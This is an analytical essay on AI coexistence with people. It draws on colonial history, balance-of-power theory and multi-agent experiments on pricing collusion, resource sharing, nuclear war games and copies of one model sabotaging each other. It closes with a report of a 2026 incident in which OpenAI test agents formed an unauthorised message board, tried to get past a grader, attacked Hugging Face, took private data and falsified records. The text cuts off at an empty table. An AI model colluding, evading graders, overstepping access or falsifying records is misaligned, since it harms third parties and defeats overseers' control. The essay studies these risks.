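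At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 East India Company soldiers, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal's army of perhaps 50,000. Clive had already made a secret deal with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept a large part of that army out of the fighting. The company made Mir Jafar the new ruler and received about £2.5 million. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and its neighbouring provinces. The company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax, and by the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 troops.

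The East India Company's directors in London often preferred trade to expensive wars, but a letter took about six months to reach India, so a conquest was over by the time they objected to it. The owners of human-level AIs could send instructions instantly, but if the AIs worked at 50 times human speed, owners who checked on them weekly would be about as far behind events as the directors were.

Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, describes a similar danger from AI companies. If faster AI research let one company pull far ahead, police and armies might have to rely on its AI for protection, including from the company itself. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would have to verify that companies did both.

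Britain eventually brought the East India Company under control. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, ended most of its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, a year after many of its Indian soldiers rebelled. Parliament could do this because it had its own army and navy. A government that depended on an AI company for its defence might not be able to do the same. The reforms also did not give Indians independence, since they replaced one foreign ruler with another.

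The ability to copy AIs makes their case more worrying. The East India Company had to recruit most of its soldiers from the people it ruled, and the rebellion of 1857 showed that they could turn against it. A company with AI workers could make more of them without persuading anyone to join. If the copies shared the same goals, they would probably all stay loyal or all rebel, and even a rebellion might not return power to people.

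### Rivals who divided other people's land

European powers fought each other for centuries, but their rivalry often failed to protect the people they colonised. Spain and Portugal agreed in 1494 to divide the lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to set rules for claiming territory in Africa, and they invited no African ruler. European states controlled roughly a tenth of the continent in 1870 and nine-tenths by 1914.

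In 1898, British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and the two countries came close to war. France withdrew, and the following year they agreed on a boundary between their areas. Each country gave up little by compromising, because the land belonged to neither, while a war would have put its own soldiers and cities at risk.

In 1900, eight rival powers sent troops to China together to suppress an uprising against foreigners. Four years later, two of them, Russia and Japan, went to war with each other, largely on Chinese soil. China suffered both when the powers cooperated and when they fought. Africans also suffered from a war between foreign powers during the First World War, when roughly 100,000 porters died serving the British in East Africa.

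The conquistadors fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and then recruited the survivors. Pizarro's companions fought a civil war in Peru. The Inca ruler Manco Inca led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the old capital. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to set the invaders against each other and prevail, and suggests that the invaders were united in the ways that mattered.

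These cases are strong evidence against the hope that competition among AIs alone would lead them to protect people. They also weaken Hanson's argument that AIs would extend their own law to people. European governments had a well-developed law of treaties and borders among themselves, but their lawyers often argued that it did not fully apply to Africans and Asians.

Britain and France could divide Africa without fear that Africans would occupy London or Paris. AIs that tried to divide human property, by contrast, would risk losing the data centres they run on, at least until they controlled the power stations and chip factories. The colonial comparison therefore fits better once AIs can supply themselves.

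### Small states and minorities

Some weak peoples gained from rivalry between stronger powers. In 1701, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, of north-eastern America made agreements with both the French and the English. For about half a century they stayed largely neutral, received gifts from both sides and could threaten to help either. After Britain defeated France in 1763, they could no longer threaten to side with the French, and they lost most of this influence.

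Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Britain and France agreed in 1896 to leave central Siam alone, partly to keep their colonies from sharing a longer border. Siam also reformed its government and gave up large territories in what are now Laos, Cambodia and Malaysia. Ethiopia bought rifles from competing European suppliers, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896.

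Poland also lay between rivals, but it did not survive. Russia, Prussia and Austria took parts of it in 1772, partly to avoid fighting each other over the balance of power, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that states between two rivals have been more likely than others to disappear since 1816. Siam's survival was unusual, which is partly why it is famous.

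Fazal also found that violent deaths of states became very rare after 1945, and attributes this largely to a norm against conquest. The norm seems to have protected small states better than clever diplomacy did. But it had powerful supporters, especially the United States, that had their own reasons to want borders left alone. A norm protecting humans would also need powerful supporters, which could be aligned AIs or other AIs that benefited from it.

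Minorities within a country depend on general law even more. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Settlers wanted the land, which had gold, and the federal government did not protect the Cherokee. In 1838, soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee west, and by a common estimate 4,000 died. The Amish, a Christian group who reject much modern technology and refuse to fight, have done far better. In 1972, the same court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish children attend school beyond the eighth grade.

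The Amish are an encouraging example because they have little power but still live much as their ancestors did, even though the society around them is far more advanced. But their neighbours had much less to gain from breaking the law than the settlers in Georgia did. The judges were also human and could imagine a government interfering with their own children. An AI would have no children, so it would have less reason to see a threat to human families as a threat to itself.

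People would find it harder to play AIs off against each other than Siam's kings found it to play off Britain and France, because AIs could negotiate faster. The kings had years to learn what each empire wanted, and letters between Bangkok and Europe took weeks. Rival AIs could settle a disagreement in an afternoon, before people could notice and exploit it.

### Whether two powers are safer than many

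Political scientists have long debated what number of great powers is most likely to keep the peace. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two is safest. Each knows its main opponent and watches it everywhere, so small changes rarely go unanswered. Neither depends heavily on allies, so an ally cannot easily drag it into a war. With several powers, each may leave a threat for the others to deal with, or follow a reckless partner into war, as Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914.

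In the same year, Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer made the opposite case in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. More powers means more relationships. Two powers form one pair, while five form ten, and a country that opposes another on one question may need its help on the next. Attention also becomes scarce. With n powers, each can give the others an average share of:

1 / (n − 1)

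On average, a power can give each rival all of its attention when there are two powers, a quarter when there are five and a tenth when there are eleven. If a power must give a rival at least 20 per cent of its attention before the two are likely to fight, the average pair falls below that level once there are more than six powers. Arms races should also slow, because only some of a rival's new weapons are aimed at any one country.

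Deutsch and Singer accepted that a system of several powers might not last. If wars occasionally destroy a power and no new ones arise, the number must eventually fall to two or one. A limit on the number of AIs could have the same effect, since it would also stop anyone from replacing lost AIs.

Statistical tests have not settled whether major powers fight less when strength is spread evenly among them. Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) compared the distribution of strength among the major powers between 1820 and 1965 with how much time those powers spent at war. In the nineteenth century, the powers fought less when strength was spread more evenly, but in the twentieth they fought less when it was more concentrated. Edward Mansfield (1992) found that major-power wars were most frequent when concentration was at middling levels.

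Ted Hopf (1991) studied Europe between 1495 and 1559, when the Habsburg and Ottoman empires came to dominate what had been a system of several powers. The amount of war hardly changed. Hopf concluded that the offence-defence balance mattered more than the number of powers. This fits Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, in which attack and defence times are important.

All these tests rely on few cases. The period from 1820 to 1965 contains only 29 five-year intervals. The clearest example of a two-power world, the Cold War, was also the first period with nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the peace between the superpowers came from having only two of them. That peace did little to protect many weaker countries. Millions of people died in wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the superpowers fought or armed opposite sides.

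Copying especially undermines Deutsch and Singer's argument, which relies on limited attention. A foreign ministry has a limited number of experienced diplomats, but an AI could assign a thousand instances to each of its rivals, limited only by its hardware. Waltz's argument might survive better, because two AIs could watch each other even more closely than two governments can. But two AIs that understood each other that well might also easily reach agreements that harm people.

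### Animals that tolerate each other

Some species that could harm each other live peacefully side by side. On the Guassa plateau in Ethiopia, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys, and the monkeys usually ignore them, although a wolf could easily carry off an infant. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) found that the wolves caught rodents in 67 per cent of their attempts among the monkeys, compared with 25 per cent elsewhere.

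Wolves catch 42 more rodents per 100 attempts when they hunt among gelada monkeys than when they hunt away from the herd, which gives them a good reason to leave infant geladas alone. Adult geladas also defend the infants. When one wolf seized an infant, the adults attacked the wolf until it let go, then drove it away. It is less clear what the monkeys gain, apart from the wolves not eating their young. The peace seems to depend on wolves continuing to prefer rodents and on adult monkeys being able to fight back.

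In other partnerships, one side controls something the other needs. Soybean plants house bacteria in their roots and feed them, and the bacteria supply nitrogen in return. Toby Kiers and colleagues (2003) surrounded some roots with air that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria there could supply very little. Those bacteria reproduced only about half as much as the others, apparently because the plant reduced their oxygen supply. The plant can punish bacteria that don't provide nitrogen, even though they vastly outnumber it and multiply much faster.

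As long as people own the electricity supply, they have control over AIs similar to a plant's control over the bacteria that supply it with nitrogen. As in Lo and Zhao's model, they would have to use that control accurately. This is easier for the plant because it reacts to the nitrogen it receives, which bacteria cannot fake. An AI may be able to produce work that looks helpful but is not.

These partnerships also change slowly, because neither wolves nor bacteria can set out to invent a replacement for their partner. People can, and they did so with horses. Around 1915, the United States had more than 20 million horses and mules, which farms and cities used for transport and ploughing. Tractors and lorries then took over the work, and by 1960 about 3 million were left. This required no hostility from owners, who bred fewer horses because feeding one cost more than it earned. Human-level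 AIs could likewise help to design robots to replace the people who repair their machines.

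## Experiments with groups of AI models

Researchers can put several AI models together in a simulated market, village or war and record what they do. Most of these experiments are short, nothing real is at stake, and the models cannot gain lasting power, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act after years of living alongside people.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures among AIs into three types. Miscoordination is when AIs that want the same outcome fail to work together. Conflict is when AIs with different goals fail to cooperate, whether or not they fight. Collusion is when AIs cooperate where people want them to compete. Miscoordination could stop aligned AIs from containing a misaligned one, and conflict could harm people who aren't involved. Collusion would defeat any plan to have AIs keep each other in check.

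The same work describes a small test of miscoordination. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two copies failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The contributors expect miscoordination to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating, but say that greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse.

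### Pricing with two to five sellers

Economists first studied AI collusion in much simpler programs. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Although the algorithms could not communicate, they learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of rounds to keep prices high and to punish any rival that undercut them, by temporarily cutting their own prices. On a scale where 0 is the profit from full competition and 100 per cent is a monopoly's profit, two algorithms reached about 85 per cent, three 64 and four 56.

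Language models collude much sooner. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, sell competing products. Each copy set a price in every round and then saw its sales and profit. The researchers told the copies to value future profit almost as much as present profit, and ran the experiment ten times for each group size, with up to 1,000 rounds per run.

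| Sellers | Average price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | They never settled |

Two sellers in full competition would charge about $1.47, and a monopoly selling both products would charge about $1.92. Prices were 22 per cent above $1.47 with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion.

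The figures probably exaggerate this effect, because the competitive price normally falls as sellers join a market. If larger groups faced the same demand equation that gives a competitive price of $1.47 for two sellers, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31, and $1.51 would still be about 15 per cent above that. The $1.51 figure is also an average of the lowest price in each run. Still, three sellers colluded almost as quickly as two, while five never settled on a common price. This gives some support to Katja Grace's argument that a few agents can organise against everyone else more easily than many can.

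Differences between the sellers also affected collusion. When one of two models cared only about immediate profit, prices were 10 per cent above the competitive level instead of 22 per cent. When only one could see its rival's past prices, they were 7 per cent above it. A language model paired with a trial-and-error algorithm like Calvano's never reached lasting collusion, apparently because the algorithm did not respond to the model's attempts to keep prices stable. But a large and a small language model colluded about as well as two equal ones, with the larger one leading. AIs that differ only in ability may therefore collude more easily than AIs that work in different ways.

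Two models that cared only about immediate profit did not collude. Making AIs impatient, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest, might therefore discourage collusion as well as attacks.

How much the models collude depends heavily on how they are set up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports final prices ranging from near-monopoly to fully competitive. Prices were competitive in some markets where the models received summaries of past prices and could see what their rivals charged. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, hiding one seller's prices from the other weakened collusion. So it is too early to say whether AIs that know more about each other collude more.

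Penalties seem to work better than warnings. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that warning DeepSeek-V3.1 models against collusion lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the models' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a seller that set its prices at random lowered prices the most. AIs that ignore a rule may still respond to incentives, as Salib and Goldstein's proposals assume.

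The sellers in these experiments could do little except choose a price. A seller that stopped cooperating lost some profit and usually had many more rounds to cooperate again. An AI invited to join a plot against people might have to decide only once, with permanent consequences, so it could choose quite differently.

### Sharing a limited resource

Conflict in this broad sense includes using up something that everyone needs. In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, AI villagers fish in the same lake, graze animals on the same pasture or manage shared pollution. If they take too much, the resource collapses instead of recovering. The researchers tested 15 models, all now more than two years old, and even the best kept the resource going in only 54 per cent of runs.

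*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups and more recent models. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Half the strategies were for users who wanted to benefit the group, and half were for selfish users. The models then turned the strategies into code, so groups of up to 256 agents could play without querying a model before every move.

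In one test, 512 simulated users each began with one of the models and one of the two attitudes. Over 2,000 generations, they tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows how they ended up. A result of 0 per cent is the lowest total the players could have earned, and 100 per cent is the highest.

| Game | Result in groups of 4 | Result in groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
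|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In large groups, selfish strategies spread and the players earned much less. Small groups did better in all three games. In the public-good and harvesting games, cooperation also survived better in small groups, probably because chance sometimes put only cooperative players in one group. Such a group earned so much that others copied its members.

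Part of the difference comes from the rules. In the public-good game, each unit a player contributes is doubled and shared equally among the whole group. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so each unit contributed loses the player almost twice as much in the larger group, whether the player is a human or an AI. Some real resources work similarly, so a few AIs might look after them better than many would. But the players could not talk to each other or find out who had been selfish, and human communities often depend on both to protect shared resources.

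A model may also cooperate out of habit, without considering what it stands to gain or lose. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game that can distinguish this habit from cooperation based on gains and losses. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120 units, there is a probability p that a disaster destroys all the units the players kept.

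If all six contribute 2 units every round, they reach 120 exactly and each keeps 20. If nobody contributes anything, each player can expect to keep:

40 × (1 − p)

This equals 20 when p is 50 per cent. Players as a group should therefore contribute if a disaster is more likely than that, and keep their money if it is less likely. A model that contributes just as much at 10 per cent as at 90 per cent is not responding to the risk. It might do well with copies of itself but badly with a partner that takes advantage of it.

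Cooperation can also weaken as models reason more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, became free-riders in public goods games, benefiting from other players' contributions without making their own.

The language of the instructions can affect how much models cooperate. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) ran a ten-round public-good game with three older models. The models cooperated less as the game went on, and often stopped cooperating sooner in Vietnamese than in English. The payoffs were the same in both languages, so one set of results does not show how cooperative a model is in general. Games may still have some predictive value. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) used them to predict how well teams of models would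 do scientific work.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used tasks closer to ordinary work. In one set of 25 scenarios, groups of 4, 8 or 16 simulated researchers each had an AI agent run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not communicate.

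Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four (about 2.6 agents on average) to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen (1.6 agents). The scenarios differed between team sizes, which could explain some of the gap. But adding an agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams' results at every size, so lack of leadership seems to have been part of the problem.

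The agents in a clinic simulation also failed to act on what they knew. Each urgent patient had an agent, and the agents had to find appointments in a full calendar. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, teams using Opus 5 succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a single agent. For 80 per cent of the patients they failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Clearer booking instructions raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from about 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's rate.

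That is mildly encouraging for coexistence, because people can write instructions and appoint leaders much more easily than they can give an AI new values. But the teams had no reason to resist the instructions, and AIs that wanted the computing budget for themselves might be less willing to follow a leader.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged 21 war games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totalling 329 turns. Each model led a fictional country with nuclear weapons. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and accidents occasionally made an action more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

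The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached three levels of nuclear escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from accidents that worsened an already extreme choice, while Gemini started one deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

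GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in 17 per cent of games without one. It won 75 per cent of the games with a deadline and none of the others. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change in behaviour. But game theory predicts this kind of behaviour when players know which round is the last. An AI that knows when its owner will replace it could be in a similar position.

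At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once nuclear weapons were involved, it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. People who learned to trust an AI through everyday dealings could make the same mistake as Claude's opponents, who relied on its earlier behaviour to predict what it would do when the stakes were higher.

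In a real war, people in both countries would have suffered from decisions they had no part in, which is the danger Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe. But Payne's games differ from a war between AIs with their own goals. The models played national leaders in a contest that always produced a winner, so refusing to concede may have seemed like good play. Human leaders, unlike the models, also know that they and their families could die in a nuclear war.

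Some evidence suggests that people would have been more cautious. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now well behind the best, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Copies of one model

Experiments with groups made up of one model can test whether identical copies act as a single party. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several such experiments with its Claude models. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents using Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21.

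This comparison overstates the group's performance, because the group produced about four times as much output and searched more of the software. In the parts that both methods searched, they produced about the same amount of output per flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so each found many that the other missed. Human-level AIs defending computer networks might therefore do best with some agents working together and others alone.

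In experiments where each AI agent held a different piece of the evidence, even the best groups reached the right answer only about 85 per cent of the time, less often than one agent with all the evidence. Making the agents more suspicious led them to reject correct objections, while making them more open left them easier to manipulate. Aligned AIs trying to expose a misaligned one could face these difficulties too.

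Anthropic also gave three copies of one model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, without knowing that the others existed. When their work kept disappearing, the copies usually assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model it studied. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a human to settle the conflict.

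Different assignments were enough to make these copies rivals even though they had the same weights, so shared training doesn't guarantee that copies will act together. People might be able to keep AIs from uniting by giving them different jobs. But the truces show that the copies could also settle their differences once they understood the situation. They asked people for help, which misaligned AIs would have less reason to do.

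A group can also behave worse than its members would alone. In an Anthropic study of 12 tasks at simulated consulting and software companies, teams of agents came up with solutions that were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026).

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) attributes part of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves problems to someone else. When one agent was appointed to look after safety and the whole team was given written safety rules, the team behaved as safely as a single agent. The experiments used only Claude models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the more general point that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. A developer that tests one copy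 of an AI may therefore miss how a thousand copies would behave.

### People and AIs in the same group

Few experiments have people and AIs deal with each other as equals. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play simple games about trust and cooperation with either an AI or a human partner. People expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human, but they were less willing to cooperate with it. So people may be the ones who exploit AIs, at least while the AIs are harmless, which would fit Salib and Goldstein's concern that AIs could not count on people to treat them fairly. But each game was brief, and the AIs could not keep track of who had cheated them.

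In a more realistic two-week experiment, Shwartz, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, persistent memory and access to a chat service, and had twenty AI researchers interact with them. Some requests were friendly and others were attempts to make the agents fail. Because the study was designed to find weaknesses, the failures it uncovered do not show how often such agents would cause trouble among ordinary users.

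When every person has an AI agent, some people can gain while others lose. In the shared-budget scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues, OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value overall, so someone who judged the system by its total output might approve of behaviour that harmed some users.

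People could also lose out if AIs prefer to deal with other AIs. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between products, research papers and films, based on one description written by a person and one by an AI. The models chose items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. They may have been responding to the writing style rather than favoring AIs. Whatever the reason, people who wrote their own advertisements and job applications would be at a disadvantage if AIs did most of the buying and hiring.

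Researchers have also found that models may protect other models from shutdown. Neither finding shows that AIs would side with each other if they had a lot to lose by doing so. In a stronger test, researchers would repeatedly offer models from different companies a real reward for helping people against another AI, over a long period.

### How alike different companies' models are

AIs from several companies can check each other only if they make different mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

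A second model may therefore catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than people expect. If each model misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and the second misses half of those the first misses, 5 per cent get past both, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were independent.

The models' values may also be converging. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that models' stated preferences became more alike as the models became more capable. Converging values would make their goals more correlated, which could help or harm people depending on how many of the AIs need to be aligned.

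In games, however, models from different companies often behave very differently. When Willis and colleagues asked models for strategies that would benefit the group, the strategies from Claude and GPT cooperated in 68 and 67 per cent of the situations in the public-good game, but Gemini's did so in only 39 per cent. In Payne's crisis games, Claude escalated steadily but stopped short of all-out war, GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced a deadline, and Gemini was hard to predict.

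Models from different companies can make similar mistakes and still differ in style. Companies train their models on much of the same text, which may give the models the same gaps in knowledge, but then train them to respond in different styles. The important question for coexistence is whether the models would pursue the same goals if they had the power to achieve them. Answers to questionnaires and moves in games are only indirect evidence of that, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested.

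### Whether AIs trained alone can cooperate

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, trace many failures among AIs to the way developers train them. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers train and test an AI against targets that do not react to it, such as stored text and fixed sets of questions.
2. Once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other AIs change their behaviour in response to it.
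3. The more aggressively the AI exploits patterns it learned in training, the faster those responses make the patterns out of date.
4. An AI can therefore do its own task perfectly and still help to produce a bad result for everyone.

In one example, three competing AI booking systems in San Francisco make phantom restaurant bookings to get as many confirmed tables as possible for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. By the evening, hundreds of people can't get a table, even though many tables in "fully booked" restaurants are empty.

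Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting loss the train-test-deploy gap. Suppose old traffic records show that a back road takes 20 minutes and the motorway 30. An AI trained on them would send drivers down the back road. If it advised every driver in the city, the back road might take 50 minutes, and the gap would be the extra 30 minutes. More accurate records of past traffic would not help, because the AI's own advice caused the delay.

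The argument is about superintelligence, but it concerns how AIs are trained more than how capable they are, so it also applies to human-level AIs. The poor performance of teams in *Worse Together* fits this argument, because single agents could do the same work much better. Other results suggest that the problem is less deep than Trivedi and colleagues think. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people settling disputes, and most copies of Mythos 5 did settle theirs. Clearer instructions or a leader often removed the gap between a team and a single agent.

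These remedies partly match what Trivedi and colleagues recommend. They want developers to test AIs among partners that adapt to them, to design rules and institutions along with the AIs themselves, and to ensure that people keep real influence over the result. People had that influence in the experiments because they chose the leaders and wrote the rules. The AIs had no opportunity to change either, but they might get one over several years of working in companies and governments.

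Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society reaches good arrangements and avoids harmful ones. By that definition, three sellers that successfully work together to keep prices high at their customers' expense are not cooperating. So even if AIs turned out to be bad at cooperating, they could still side with each other against people.

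## Observed behaviour of AI agents in real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in isolation from one another made contact, divided up work and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had designed the group or asked for the attack, so the incident avoids one weakness of laboratory games, where researchers decide what the agents can do to each other. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For it, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

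### How the group formed

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the later attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

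Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among these.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this unauthorised message board.

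Within hours, the agents had a shortcut to the correct flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they concluded that the automatic grader would reject any flag an agent had not obtained in the intended way. They spent days trying to get past this check. OpenAI's version did not include it, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks.

Many of the agents came to think that Hugging Face might hold information about the grader. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose within hours from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. In total, about 700 took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, though some may have done so only briefly. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and took some private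 data. At least 7 per cent of those METR studied falsified small parts of their own records while looking for ways to mislead the grader.

The timing partly fits the mathematical model of this incident in which a discovery, rather than influence from other agents, made many agents willing to attack. But the messages METR collected show that agents influenced one another a great deal, including through direct orders.

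### Coordinators and rules

The agent that started the message board was running short of computing budget when another agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left. The first agent gave the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer became the group's main organiser. In its reasoning, the newcomer decided to delegate instead of trying to "own everything".

One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which passed on parts of the work. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments made while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. The group seems to have been organised more like a volunteer project with a few busy organisers than like an army.

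The agents also made rules for sharing work. An agent could own a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not replying. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It announced a countdown and put the copy in place when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

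Other attempts at coordination went badly. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that someone had changed work it had asked everyone to leave alone, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking their shared queue. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, at least 19 agents began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

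In these quarrels, the agents objected to others getting in their way. METR reports no faction that tried to stop the attack.

Shared training may help explain why the agents organised so easily. They often understood messages that look far too short to make sense, and METR suggests this may be because similar AIs were working on similar tasks. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. On 6 July, OpenAI wiped a message board that predated the main one, and agents built new boards within about a day of the tests resuming.

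### Pressure to sacrifice one's own task

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task. The main organiser often appointed a recruiter to look for agents with little budget left. Recruiters also pressured agents that had already seen a flag obtained by the shortcut. The group called these agents "poisoned" because it believed the grader would fail them anyway.

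One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to "please honor" its commitment, saying that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent weighed the budget it would give up against "continuity and fairness", and apparently decided to go ahead. An agent with a very large budget left also hesitated, but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

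An agent would not need to care much about the others to reason like this. Suppose it thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and that its sacrifice would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain three in total. If it values another agent's success even a hundredth as much as its own, it should volunteer.

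Agents that still hoped to pass could be more careful. The agent that first proposed a certain kind of experiment cancelled its own trial minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

METR found that some agents shared what they had learned as their runs were ending, even though this brought them no benefit. It noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, by contrast, selfish strategies spread through large groups. Incentives may explain the difference, since the agents in OpenAI's test had separate tasks and lost nothing when another agent succeeded.

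### Why agents joined the attack

METR had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
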